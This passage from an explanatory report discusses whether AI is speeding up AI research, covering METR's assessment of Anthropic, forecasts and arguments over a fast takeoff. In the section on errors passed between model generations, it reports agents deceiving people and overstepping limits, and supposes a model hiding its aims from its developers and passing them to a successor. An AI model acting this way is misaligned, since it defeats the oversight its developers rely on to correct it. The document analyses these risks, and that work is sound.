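The speed-up also depends on how much of the new code is useful. If AI speeds up important code less than routine code, Kwa's estimate falls to between 2.3 and 2.7. AI-written code can also be longer than necessary. In METR's early trial, programmers wrote about 1.8 times as many lines when they could use AI, though with a wide margin of error. Allowing for the extra length lowers the estimate to around 2. If AI code were 1.5 times as long as necessary and half of it had almost no value, Anthropic would have only 2.7 times as much useful code, and the first formula would give a speed-up of about 1.6.

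Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5, though some colleagues at METR disagree with the assumptions and conclusion. The estimate would be higher if it included any help AI gives with reading, planning or interpreting results.

Faster researchers do not speed up AI progress by the same amount, because they still need chips for experiments. Kwa cites a rule of thumb from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, which estimates the speed-up in progress by raising the researcher speed-up to the power 0.55. By this rule, making researchers 2.5 times as fast makes progress about 1.7 times as fast, and doubling the pace of progress requires a researcher speed-up of 3.5. This could explain why Anthropic said in April 2026 that AI was "well short" of doubling the pace of its progress, even though its engineers were merging several times as much code.

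### METR's assessment of Anthropic

To find out whether the models themselves were improving faster, METR needed data from inside Anthropic, which it used for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the work. METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff on the project from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. They did not test the unreleased models.

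METR took no payment, though Anthropic provided free access to its models. One member of the team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that person's work. METR had also planned to check how Anthropic divides its computing power between safety and making models more capable, but Anthropic dropped that part before METR had reached a conclusion.

The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. This helps because a single benchmark stops being informative once models get nearly everything right. METR compared how fast Anthropic's scores rose before and after October 2025. It included models that Anthropic never released, using the date when most employees could use each one.

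Scores for Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that this interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other assumptions about how difficulty is distributed across the test questions give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR found that most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well.

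When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are. If the earlier scores were too low, some of Anthropic's apparent acceleration is measurement error.

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, but would not have been surprised by a speedup closer to 1.3 or 3 times. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) described the finding as AI development going twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's conclusion is narrower because it covers only well-specified tasks, and METR is uncertain how far the gains extend to other work.

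#### A jump or a faster trend?

A company's scores can jump when it releases one unusually large model and then go back to rising at their old pace, which would not be a self-improvement loop. Mowshowitz (2026) concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a single jump when Mythos arrived can explain most of the change in public models. The unreleased models make that explanation much less plausible because they continue the faster trend.

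In *dprkay's Shortform*, the pseudonymous LessWrong user dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph with both a jump at Mythos and a trend 1.63 times as steep as before, and found that this also matched the data quite well. There are too few models to tell how much of the change was a jump and how much was a steeper trend. But even with the jump, the steeper trend would be a considerable lasting acceleration.

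#### How much of it is due to AI?

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It thinks factors other than AI were important in late 2025, but guesses, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current increase. Anthropic's employees disagreed about the share. According to Brinsa, one researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up and now try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

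If progress is 1.9 times as fast and AI accounts for 80 per cent of the increase, AI alone raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old rate. The same calculation gives about 1.3 when applied to the figure of 1.4 for all developers. Both are real accelerations, but they imply very different amounts of work by AI.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without people, though researchers described early signs of such contributions.

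#### What Anthropic withheld

Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors move faster. The removed material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, details of possible bottlenecks and METR's reasons for attributing so much of the acceleration to AI. Outsiders can therefore partly check the benchmark trend, but they have to rely on METR's judgement about what caused it.

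There is some reason to trust METR's conclusions. METR kept control of them, and Mowshowitz reports that its team had not expected a substantial acceleration. Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that it was "hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up research.

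Anthropic's August 2026 risk report shows why outside access matters. The published version stated that AI had made the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below 2, and although Anthropic thought this more likely too high than too low, exceeding 2 seemed plausible to the company. METR calculated an acceleration factor of 1.97 from one leading indicator in the private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thinks those models may already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI-driven research.

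### Longer tasks

METR also measures AI models' time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled person needs. A model with a ten-hour horizon may finish a ten-hour task much sooner than a person would.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported in November that time horizons on METR's tasks, mostly in software, were doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025. Anthropic gives an older doubling time of seven months. The change from seven months to 3.6 means that growth is nearly twice as fast, which is similar to the speed-up METR estimates from the capability index.

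The two measures are not fully independent, because both rely heavily on tasks that a program can mark. Time horizons don't show why models improved, so they support the finding that progress has sped up but not the claim that AI caused it. They are also becoming harder to measure, since testing a 27-hour task requires skilled people who will spend several days on it.

### Other AI companies

Other companies also use AI this way. *AI is now building its own successor* (Barrett, 2026) reported in September that leading laboratories had made two separate disclosures in one week about AI increasingly building its own next version. *A New Report Sheds Light on the Secretive Race* (Perrigo, 2026), published in TIME in October, covers a report on how companies including OpenAI and Anthropic are pursuing self-improving AI while warning of its dangers. METR's estimate of 1.4 for all developers is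 the closest thing to a measured rate for the industry, but it doesn't show what happened inside any company other than Anthropic.

Revenue is an outside measure of progress across several companies, but it is easy to misread. Todd shows in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. This growth sped up as Anthropic became a larger part of the total, since Anthropic had been growing tenfold a year and OpenAI three- to fourfold. Similarly, the best available AI model can start improving faster when a company that improves quickly overtakes one that improves slowly, even if neither company has sped up.

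### From doubled progress to ten times the labour

Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, argues that if AI has roughly doubled the pace of progress, it must be making Anthropic's researchers far more than twice as fast. The argument has three steps.

Cotra first separates the contribution of algorithms from that of chips. Growth in training compute has not sped up, so algorithms must be improving more than twice as fast as before if the growth of effective compute has doubled. If algorithms used to provide half of that growth, they must now be improving 3 times as fast, and if they provided two thirds, 2.5 times. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the size of the acceleration and AI's part in it.

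The second step treats researchers' labour and the computing used for their experiments as separate inputs. Cotra assumes the two are about equally important, so research input rises only with the square root of labour. Making algorithms improve 2 to 3 times as fast then takes 4 to 9 times the labour.

The third step allows for ideas getting harder to find. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, while the number of human researchers grows at about its old rate. AI's contribution therefore has to keep rising to maintain the new pace. Cotra estimates that after several months it would need to have increased about tenfold, though the figure could be substantially more or less.

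Ten times the labour here means that each researcher gets ten days of work done in a day, which would help much more than having ten times as many researchers. Cotra notes a similar figure from informal Slack polls, in which Anthropic staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast. This agreement adds little, because METR treated the polls as very loose evidence and programmers in its first trial could not tell whether AI had sped them up or slowed them down.

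The answer depends heavily on the starting point. The table applies Cotra's first two steps to different readings of METR's results, assuming that algorithms previously provided half of the growth.

| Pace compared with before | Share of the increase due to AI | Pace with AI's effect alone | Algorithms must improve | Labour must rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | all | 2 times | 3 times as fast | 9-fold |
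| 1.9 times | 80% | 1.7 times | 2.4 times as fast | 6-fold |
| 1.4 times | 80% | 1.3 times | 1.6 times as fast | 2.7-fold |

The last row is close to Kwa's estimate of 2.5, which came from different data. But that estimate is for the second quarter of 2026, and Anthropic has since built better models, so a higher figure for October would not contradict it.

In the older estimate by Ho and Whitfill, computing accounts for about two thirds of research input. Tripling the pace of algorithmic progress through extra labour alone would then take 27 times as much labour. Few people would believe that AI has already made researchers 27 times as fast, so either computing matters less than that estimate suggests or AI has contributed less to the acceleration.

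Cotra then asks what happens if the acceleration compounds, with better models further speeding up researchers, who then build still better models. A naive extrapolation of this trend leads to superintelligence within a year. This step is weaker than the inference about labour because it holds only if AI's help grows faster than the remaining ideas become harder to find. One year of faster progress cannot show whether AI's help will grow that fast.

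Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, keeps these two questions apart. Davidson sees METR's results as strong evidence that AI will take over AI research sooner than expected, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating. The loop has three links:

- Better models provide more research labour. Davidson now thinks this link is much stronger than before, since a moderate improvement in models brought a large increase in labour.
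- More labour produces more research. This link also looks stronger, because progress sped up although growth in computing did not. That counts against models in which a shortage of chips cancels almost all the benefit of extra labour. A shortage could still slow things down later.
- More research produces better models. The evidence here changed only slightly, because some recent progress came from new training methods that made improvement easier for a time.

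Davidson concludes that continued acceleration "still could go either way", but expects full automation to make AI progress two to three times as fast even without it.

### How forecasts have changed

METR's results led some forecasters to bring their dates forward sharply. The AI Futures Project, a research group known for the scenario *AI 2027*, published its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* five days after METR's assessment. Its authors all now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. Previously, even the author with the shortest forecast had given it only a 50 per cent chance of arriving before 2029. The authors also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

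Mowshowitz quotes a similar forecast by Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated Anthropic's internal data on automation. If that trend continued, Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and might do nearly all of it by the end of that year. These forecasts draw on data from the same company, so they are not independent evidence. If Anthropic's acceleration is smaller than METR estimates, all of them become less plausible.

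Davidson is less confident of an intelligence explosion than the AI Futures Project, and other forecasters give far later dates for broad automation. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs large surveys of predictions, asked experts and people with strong forecasting records when AI would beat nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the institute's June 2026 report, gives median answers of 2050 for the experts and 2047 for the forecasters, assuming that it happens this century. This milestone is much broader than automating AI research, and the survey took place in April and May, before METR's assessment. Those differences don't easily explain a gap of two decades, which probably also reflects disagreement about whether faster AI research soon leads to AI that can do everything else.

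### Do the benchmarks measure the right thing?

In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) objects that METR's evidence comes mostly from tasks whose answers a program can check. AI companies train models directly on such tasks, so the rapid gains in coding and mathematics, though real, do not show that models are getting better at the other things they would need to do to improve themselves.

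Salvaggio's objection is consistent with much of the evidence on research taste. Kirgis and colleagues found that agents could do all the engineering for a research project and still produce papers that experts rejected. METR also limits its claim to well-specified tasks. But a company does not need AI with good judgement to speed up its work, since researchers can supply the judgement while AI writes the code. The objection is therefore stronger against forecasts of full automation than against METR's finding that AI is already helping.

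Salvaggio also compares a closed self-improvement loop to a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker until the sound turns into noise. Copies of one model tend to choose the same tasks and ideas, so the loop would run out of variety. This happened on a small scale when Anthropic's research agents received no separate starting directions and soon settled on a few similar ideas. But Anthropic's researchers still choose directions and bring in outside ideas, so its current process is not a closed loop. To test the objection, researchers would have to remove that human input and see how long progress continued.

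Anthropic's commercial interests are another reason for caution. Salvaggio points out that METR's assessment appeared shortly before Anthropic was due to sell shares to the public, at a hoped-for valuation of $1.4 trillion. A company in that position has an interest in appearing to move fast. But Anthropic chose the more cautious wording. Its public report in August put the speed-up below 2, while METR, according to Brinsa, thought "roughly 2" would have been more informative. Anthropic also had no control over METR's conclusions.

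Published data show fairly clearly that benchmark scores are rising faster. The data are much less informative about open-ended research, where nobody has a comparable series of results going back several years. Anthropic could test the cause more directly by randomly assigning research teams either its newest model or an older one, then comparing what they achieved after several months. Comparing whole teams would capture projects that people would not attempt without AI, which METR's single-task trials could not capture. The drawback is that teams with the older model might fall behind.

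## Why might a fast takeoff be undesirable, and what speaks for speed?

In July 2025, Hassabis doubted whether a program that improves itself would be desirable, because it could lead to a hard takeoff. The case for going slower depends on three claims: a fast takeoff is likely enough to matter, it would be dangerous, and people could avoid it. Each claim needs its own evidence, and many people accept only some of them.

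Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, thinks an intelligence explosion probably won't happen. But in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, an interview recorded in July 2026, he argues that even a temporary acceleration would be dangerous, and that the US and China could eventually agree not to build superintelligence. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, mainly doubts that slowing down would work, arguing that it would just let adversaries catch up, as Berkowitz reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026). Bostrom accepts that the danger may be great but thinks a long delay would usually do people alive today more harm than good (Bostrom, 2026, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*).

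A small survey from August 2025 shows how much the first two claims can differ. METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight experts on AI forecasting and ten superforecasters, who have exceptionally good records on general questions, how likely it was that, before 2029, effective compute would grow as much in two years as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median answer was 20 per cent among the experts and 8 per cent among the superforecasters. When both groups assumed that AI could outdo human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month, their answers were much closer, at 20.5 and 18 per cent.

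The experts and superforecasters disagreed much more about the consequences. The survey asked about four extreme events, such as world energy use doubling or halving within a year. The experts' median estimate was above 18 per cent for every event, and the superforecasters' was below 0.5 per cent. Both groups gave higher estimates when asked to suppose a threefold or tenfold acceleration, but this did not close the gap. The experts generally thought a threefold acceleration would mean that artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI with the full range of human abilities, had arrived. The superforecasters were split on that, and expected physical barriers and human intervention to prevent the worst outcomes. With 18 participants the exact figures mean little, but the survey suggests that better evidence about speed would not resolve the disagreement about danger.

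### Hassabis in 2026

According to Axios' *DeepMind CEO*, Hassabis said in May 2026 that self-improvement would bring clear gains in research speed, but that "there are also risks with that type of system." He described the situation at the time as "soft self-improvement", in which coding agents make engineers much more productive but AI does not yet get better on its own. He expected AGI around 2030, possibly in 2029, and thought safety work needed to speed up.

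In a talk at Stanford University, which McDowell (2026) published in June, he also described the path to AGI he would have preferred. The best scientists would have developed it at a shared research facility like CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, where they could criticise one another's ideas and test each step. AGI might have arrived ten years later, but people could have benefited in the meantime from specialised systems such as AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins.

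Hassabis said AI companies are in a prisoners' dilemma. A company that rushes to release its models can get ahead of careful rivals and avoid falling behind those that also rush. Each company therefore has a reason to rush, though all of them would be better off if everyone took time to make their models safe. A similar race between the US and China makes this harder to fix.

In September 2026, Amodei published an essay calling on AI companies to slow down. According to Berkowitz, Hassabis, by then chair of Google DeepMind and Alphabet's chief scientist, wrote that the details needed work but the direction was right. Hassabis's statements show that he would accept a later AGI in return for more care in building it, but none of them is a prediction that a hard takeoff will happen.

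### Errors passed from model to model

Today's models sometimes act against their developers' wishes. A model that builds its successor could pass this tendency on, by accident or on purpose. If nobody removes it, the tendency could grow over many generations until people lose control. Anthropic considers this a possible outcome of full self-improvement and adds that such failures could become less well understood as they became more frequent. Ord gives the example of a future GPT-8 that hides its real aims while designing GPT-9. If it gave GPT-9 the same aims, one bad model could compromise all later ones.

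Some evidence supports the starting point. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) found that agents used inside AI companies routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits on hard tasks, though METR knew of no egregious attempts to gain long-term power outside artificial tests.

A toy calculation with invented numbers shows how a small problem could grow. Suppose the first model misbehaves in 0.1 per cent of its tasks, and each successor would, without checks, misbehave 20 per cent more often than the model that built it. Checks before each release remove a fixed share of the failures.

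| Share of failures removed each time | After 10 generations | After 20 generations | After 30 generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6% | 3.8% | 24% |
| 10% | 0.2% | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| 20% | 0.07% | 0.04% | 0.03% |

The failure rate rises if the checks remove less than about 17 per cent of failures per generation and falls if they remove more. A low failure rate today is therefore less reassuring than it looks, because the long-run rate depends on the share of failures the checks continue to remove.

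The growth in this example depends on the number of generations, so it could happen in a slow takeoff too. But 30 generations would take 15 years at six months each, and only about 14 months at two weeks each. Developers would have as many chances to catch a problem in the fast case, but far less time for each one. Some failures would also be hard to detect, and checks that remove only the visible ones could leave a model that looks better than it is.

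The best reply is that errors need not grow, because a more capable model may be better at finding faults in its successor. Anthropic also thinks well-aligned models might discover new safety methods, or decide to stop if they could not find any. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the risk of losing control is not fixed, because it depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they understand its inner workings, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong.

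Ord also thinks today's gradual process is somewhat safer than the older picture of one program rewriting itself, because people can correct mistakes along the way instead of having to specify human values perfectly in advance. These are good reasons to think the problem is manageable, but they all depend on people having enough time to find faults and respond to them.

### Research and review that take time

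Some safety work is hard to speed up, because researchers have to understand a result before they can rely on it, and some faults appear only after people have used a system for months. If a self-improvement loop speeds up capabilities more than this work, each new level of ability arrives with less safety research behind it. Ord makes this argument, and *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives it as a reason to slow down. Hassabis said at Stanford that progress was already moving faster than understanding, and that leading scientists would not agree even on a short list of checks.

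Safety research can speed up and still fall behind capabilities research. If AI made capabilities research ten times as fast and safety research four times as fast, safety researchers would do four times as much work each year but 60 per cent less for each step in capability.

Anthropic has already seen a mild version of this. As its engineers began to produce more code, human review became a bottleneck, so the company now has Claude review proposed changes as well. Anthropic found that automatic review of every change would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past claude.ai failures. That is a real improvement, since skilled engineers had missed those bugs, but the review would still have missed about two thirds.

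AI could help with the research too. Claude's agents have already outdone human researchers in Anthropic's project on how weak models can train stronger ones. OpenAI also thinks self-improvement could help align models with human intentions. But ABC News' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026) quotes the company as saying this does not mean rapid self-improvement is "necessarily an outcome we should pursue".

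Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after the first AGI-level system exists, because researchers could then study the actual system instead of guessing about it, and could get its help with their work. This supports reaching that point quickly, but it also counts against a hard takeoff, which would leave little time to study the system before a much more capable one replaced it.

How much AI can help with safety research depends on whether people can check its work faster than they could do it themselves. They often can when there is a reliable test, though agents may game the test. It is much harder to test whether a model would behave differently if it knew nobody was watching. An AI that does safety research may also share the faults of the AI it studies.

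Some people who worry about losing control think slowing down is not enough. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) compares AI development to driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. Slowing from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour does not make this safe, so the driver should stop. The comparison works if nobody can see the edge at any speed. But if safety research gradually clears the fog, slowing down improves the chance of seeing the edge in time.

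### Fewer warnings

People learned to make cars safer by seeing what went wrong with early, weaker ones. Ord argues that AI could become safer in the same way if it improves gradually, because recoverable failures would lead to better rules and designs. If AI instead made five years' progress in one year, it might skip that stage, and the first serious failure could come from a system too capable for people to correct.

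Hassabis similarly told Axios that Anthropic's Mythos model had caught businesses and governments unprepared and was probably "a good warning shot across the bow". He called the coming year of AI agents a practice run for AGI, but a practice run is useful only if people have time afterwards to fix what went wrong.

Slower development does not guarantee that anyone will act on a warning, and a complete pause could reduce the number of warnings. Bostrom points out that during a pause the world gains no experience with slightly stronger models. If the pause comes too early and nothing bad happens, people may also be less willing to pause later, when it would do more good. These objections to pausing are much weaker against slower but steady progress, which would still let people learn from each generation of models.

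### How a small lead could grow

Ord argues that a self-improvement loop would widen the gap between the leading company and its rivals. When two companies improve at the same steady rate, one that starts a year behind stays a year behind. But suppose the leader starts the loop first and makes five years' worth of progress in the next year. When its rival reaches the point where the leader started the loop, 12 months later, the gap has grown from one year's progress to five. A one-month lead would grow to five months in the same way.

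A lead like this would become lasting dominance only if the leader turned better AI into wealth, military strength or political control before others caught up. AI could make that easier because it reduces the number of people whose cooperation a would-be ruler needs. Anthropic expects that even without full self-improvement, AI could let 100 people do the work of 10,000 or more, and that a government could use such systems to watch its entire population. Hassabis said at Stanford that it would be wrong for the benefits to go to only a few people, companies or countries.

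One good reply is that knowledge spreads. Hassabis noted that almost anyone can now use AI close to the laboratories' best after a delay of only a few months. Another good reply is that intelligence does not immediately bring power. Ord compares a new superintelligence to a brilliant university graduate who lacks the experience and trust needed to run a large company. He thinks filling that gap could take from six months to 20 years, depending on the job.

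Both replies are more convincing for a takeoff that lasts years than for one that lasts weeks. A rival three months behind can do little about a lead that becomes decisive within two months. A company could also keep its best model private and use it only for its own research, and then the publicly available models would reveal little about how far ahead it was.

### What rivals might do

The expectation of a fast takeoff can be dangerous even if no takeoff follows. If governments believe that the first country to build superintelligence could disarm the others, each has a reason to race, and a country that is losing has a reason to attack before the leader succeeds. Ord compares this to building a missile defence system. If the US seemed close to technology that could make China's nuclear weapons useless, China would have a strong incentive to strike first. Ord therefore thinks a strategy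 of building superintelligence first overlooks the other side's best response.

A pre-emptive attack would also be extremely risky for the attacker, especially against a country with nuclear weapons. Leaders would have to be confident both that their rival was close to success and that an attack would stop it. The estimates of *r* show how little confidence anyone can have that a rival is close. This uncertainty may make an attack less likely, but it discourages racing much less, because racing is a smaller step and easier to justify.

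Fear could also lead to cooperation. Ord expects an agreement between the US and China to become easier as AI's dangers become more visible, because leaders would be protecting their own families and countries. Such an agreement is more plausible if takeoff is slow, since a fast one would leave little time to negotiate once the danger became obvious.

### Institutions that work in years

Laws, courts and elections take months or years to respond. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares political institutions to Treebeard, the *Lord of the Rings* character who needs a whole day to say hello. If AI changes faster than these institutions can respond, the people who control it will make the important decisions before anyone else has a say. Hassabis estimates that AGI could have ten times the impact of the Industrial Revolution and arrive ten times as fast, over a decade instead of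 a century. He supports regulation but thinks it usually moves too slowly, and that rules designed two years ago would already be badly out of date.

The most common reply, which Narayanan and Kapoor give, is that slow institutions also slow down AI's effects. Anthropic similarly argues that in a world with full self-improvement, more intelligence could not show what a drug does over decades of use or bring an election forward, so most people would still feel the pace of these slower processes.

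This is more reassuring about benefits than about harms, because attackers can use a new system without the approval process a hospital has to go through. In the first weeks of Project Glasswing, a programme to find weaknesses in important software, Claude Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 serious ones. According to Anthropic, the bottleneck then moved from finding weaknesses to fixing them quickly enough. Attackers with a similar model could exploit some of those weaknesses before anyone fixed them.

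### The cost of delay

The strongest argument for speed is that delay leads to preventable deaths. About 170,000 people die every day, mostly from ageing and disease. If superintelligence could prevent most of these deaths, each year of delay would result in tens of millions more. Bostrom therefore compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal condition, not to Russian roulette.

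Bostrom begins with a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. Without it, the average person alive today has about 40 years left. With it, medicine might keep everyone's chance of dying as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, which would give a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If *x* is the probability that the launch kills everyone, launching raises average life expectancy when

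(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any *x* below about 97 per cent. If medicine added only 20 years of life, the limit would be 33 per cent.

In a more realistic version, people can wait while safety research reduces the risk. Waiting is worthwhile as long as a safer launch saves more years of life than people lose by dying in the meantime. Let *m*<sub>0</sub> be the yearly death rate before launch, which Bostrom sets at 1/40, and *m*<sub>1</sub> the rate afterwards, 1/1,400. Let *k* be the rate at which the risk falls, which is about 0.105 if the risk falls by 10 per cent a year. The best time to launch is when the risk has dropped to

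(*m*<sub>0</sub> − *m*<sub>1</sub>) / (*m*<sub>0</sub> + *k*)

The table gives the waiting times that follow from this formula, and the last row gives the risk at which waiting stops being worthwhile.

| Risk at the start | Risk falls 1% a year | 10% a year | 50% a year | 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | no wait | no wait | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | no wait | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
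| 50% | no wait | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 80% | 14.3 years | 13.8 years | 4.6 years | 1.9 years |
| **Launch once risk falls to** | 69% | 19% | 3.4% | 1.0% |

A long wait is unnecessary if safety research goes very fast and achieves little if it goes very slowly. The longest waits come when the risk is high and falls slowly or moderately. Bostrom also finds that caring less about the distant future or being averse to risk usually lengthens the wait. Giving priority to people who are old, ill or poor shortens it, because they have less to lose and less time to wait.

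Bostrom advises moving quickly towards AGI and then being ready to pause for some months or a few years before using it fully. The model therefore supports speed before AGI, but not a hard takeoff afterwards.

Among other weaknesses, the model overstates the harm of a short delay, because it assumes that 2.5 per cent of people, or about 200 million, die each year. Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million a year, or 0.8 per cent, since most people are far from old age. At this lower rate, a starting risk of 20 per cent that falls by 10 per cent a year would justify waiting around ten years instead of eight months.

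The benefits may also come more slowly than the model assumes. Bostrom accepts that AI systems just short of AGI would be unlikely to cut death rates quickly, because clinical trials take time. Hassabis's preferred path would further reduce the harm from waiting by using specialised AI for medicine. Amodei expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years. He feels the urgency personally, as his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, but he still wants to slow down.

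A deeper objection is that an average ignores who bears the losses. Bostrom notes that *x* can also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. The same arithmetic would then make it acceptable to kill 97 per cent of people for certain if the other 3 per cent each lived 1,400 years. Few people would agree to that. Patients also choose surgery for themselves, whereas launching superintelligence would impose the risk on everyone. Ord argues that anyone who imposes such a risk on strangers should have to meet ordinary standards of evidence, and that building superintelligence would be extraordinarily hard to justify if less than half of humanity wanted it.

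Bostrom's model deliberately leaves out future generations. If we count them, and humanity could otherwise survive for a million years, a one-year delay would lose about a millionth of that future. The delay would be worthwhile if it reduced the risk of extinction by more than about one in a million, ignoring other dangers in the meantime. Most of the disagreement between Bostrom's conclusion and the case for long delay is about whether people who do not yet exist should count.

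Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, found that accepting a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity, but that people who cared only about their own survival should accept a higher risk. This is a reason not to leave the decision to a few people, particularly if they are old or expect to profit. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, rejects Bostrom's paper as accelerationism, which he finds abhorrent in present circumstances.

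### Unused chips

A pause could also make a later takeoff faster. If companies stop training more capable models but chips and algorithms keep improving, progress could jump when training resumes. Bostrom lists this among the ways a pause could do more harm than good.

The size of the jump depends on what people do during the pause. At the growth rates Genewein and colleagues report, three years of better hardware alone would let a company afford a training run about 3.4 times as large. If spending on chips also kept growing as before, the largest run would be about 53 times as large. But companies would have less reason to keep buying chips they could not use to train better models. Ord thinks a long halt could discourage such investment, and that governments could also restrict the few companies that make essential chipmaking equipment. The argument is therefore strongest against a short,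 complete pause that everyone expects to end. It hardly applies to slower development in which companies keep using their chips.

### Careful and careless developers

If only the most careful developers slow down, the least careful may overtake them, which could leave everyone less safe. Sacks makes this argument about US companies and foreign adversaries. Anthropic partly accepts it. Berkowitz quotes Amodei as saying that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over authoritarian countries, chiefly China. If they slow down more than that, Amodei expects Chinese projects to pull ahead and create a serious security risk.

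This limits how much the leader can slow down alone, but it does not show that the leader should go as fast as it can. A country with a six-month lead could use some of it for safety and still be ahead. Bostrom finds this kind of delay relatively attractive because it needs no new authority to enforce and ends when a competitor catches up. He also thinks companies lead one another by only a few months, so one company acting alone would gain little time.

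The argument also assumes that people can tell which developers are careful. Any company can call itself careful, and one that uses up its safety margin to stay ahead becomes less so. OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, agrees that safety measures slow development but thinks they are worth it, and has said that American competitive pressure should not justify recklessness. Meta's head, Mark Zuckerberg, opposes a coordinated slowdown, according to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026).

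### Is a hard takeoff too unlikely to plan for?

Some people think a hard takeoff is so unlikely that it should not guide policy. In their view, slowing AI would certainly do some harm, while the danger it is meant to prevent is speculative. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI will soon be able to do the parts of research that slow down the rest. According to ABC News, John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told the Associated Press that AI has helped build its successors for years, and that attempts to have models improve AI systems had brought minor gains instead of creative leaps.

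In the same article, Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, said AI companies were now much closer to such leaps. He called the pursuit of autonomous self-improvement probably the worst idea in human history. METR's evidence that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled makes a fast takeoff harder to dismiss than a year earlier, but a doubling is still far from a takeoff that lasts days or months.

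An unlikely disaster can still be worth a large effort to prevent if it is bad enough. Ord points out that a 1 per cent chance of human extinction amounts to about 80 million expected deaths, more than in the Second World War. About 170,000 people die each day, so it takes about 15 months for 80 million people to die. Suppose superintelligence would end all those deaths at once. Counting only people alive now, a 15-month delay would then be expected to save about as many lives as it lost if it lowered the risk of extinction by one percentage point.

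This kind of calculation is only as reliable as its probabilities, and nobody can measure a 1 per cent chance of something that has never happened. Similar reasoning could justify burdensome precautions against many imagined disasters. A small chance of a hard takeoff therefore supports measures that take little effort, such as tracking how much research AI does, much more clearly than stopping AI development. Ord's case for caution does not depend on a hard takeoff, since a year or two of unusually rapid progress could also outpace safety research and widen the gap between the leader and everyone else.

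## What is being done to keep the pace under human decision?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a policy that sets a threshold at which AI-driven research would call for extra precautions. The policies are voluntary, and each company judges for itself whether it has reached its threshold. Anthropic said in November 2026 that it had. Independent evaluators now work inside Anthropic and OpenAI, but they can do no more than publish their findings.

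### Three companies, three thresholds

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives two ways of reaching its threshold for automated research. One is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which means within a factor of five. The other is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, which has three conditions:

- Anthropic observes or expects capabilities to improve twice as fast as it would expect without much help from AI, and twice as fast as the best sustained rate it has seen without such help.
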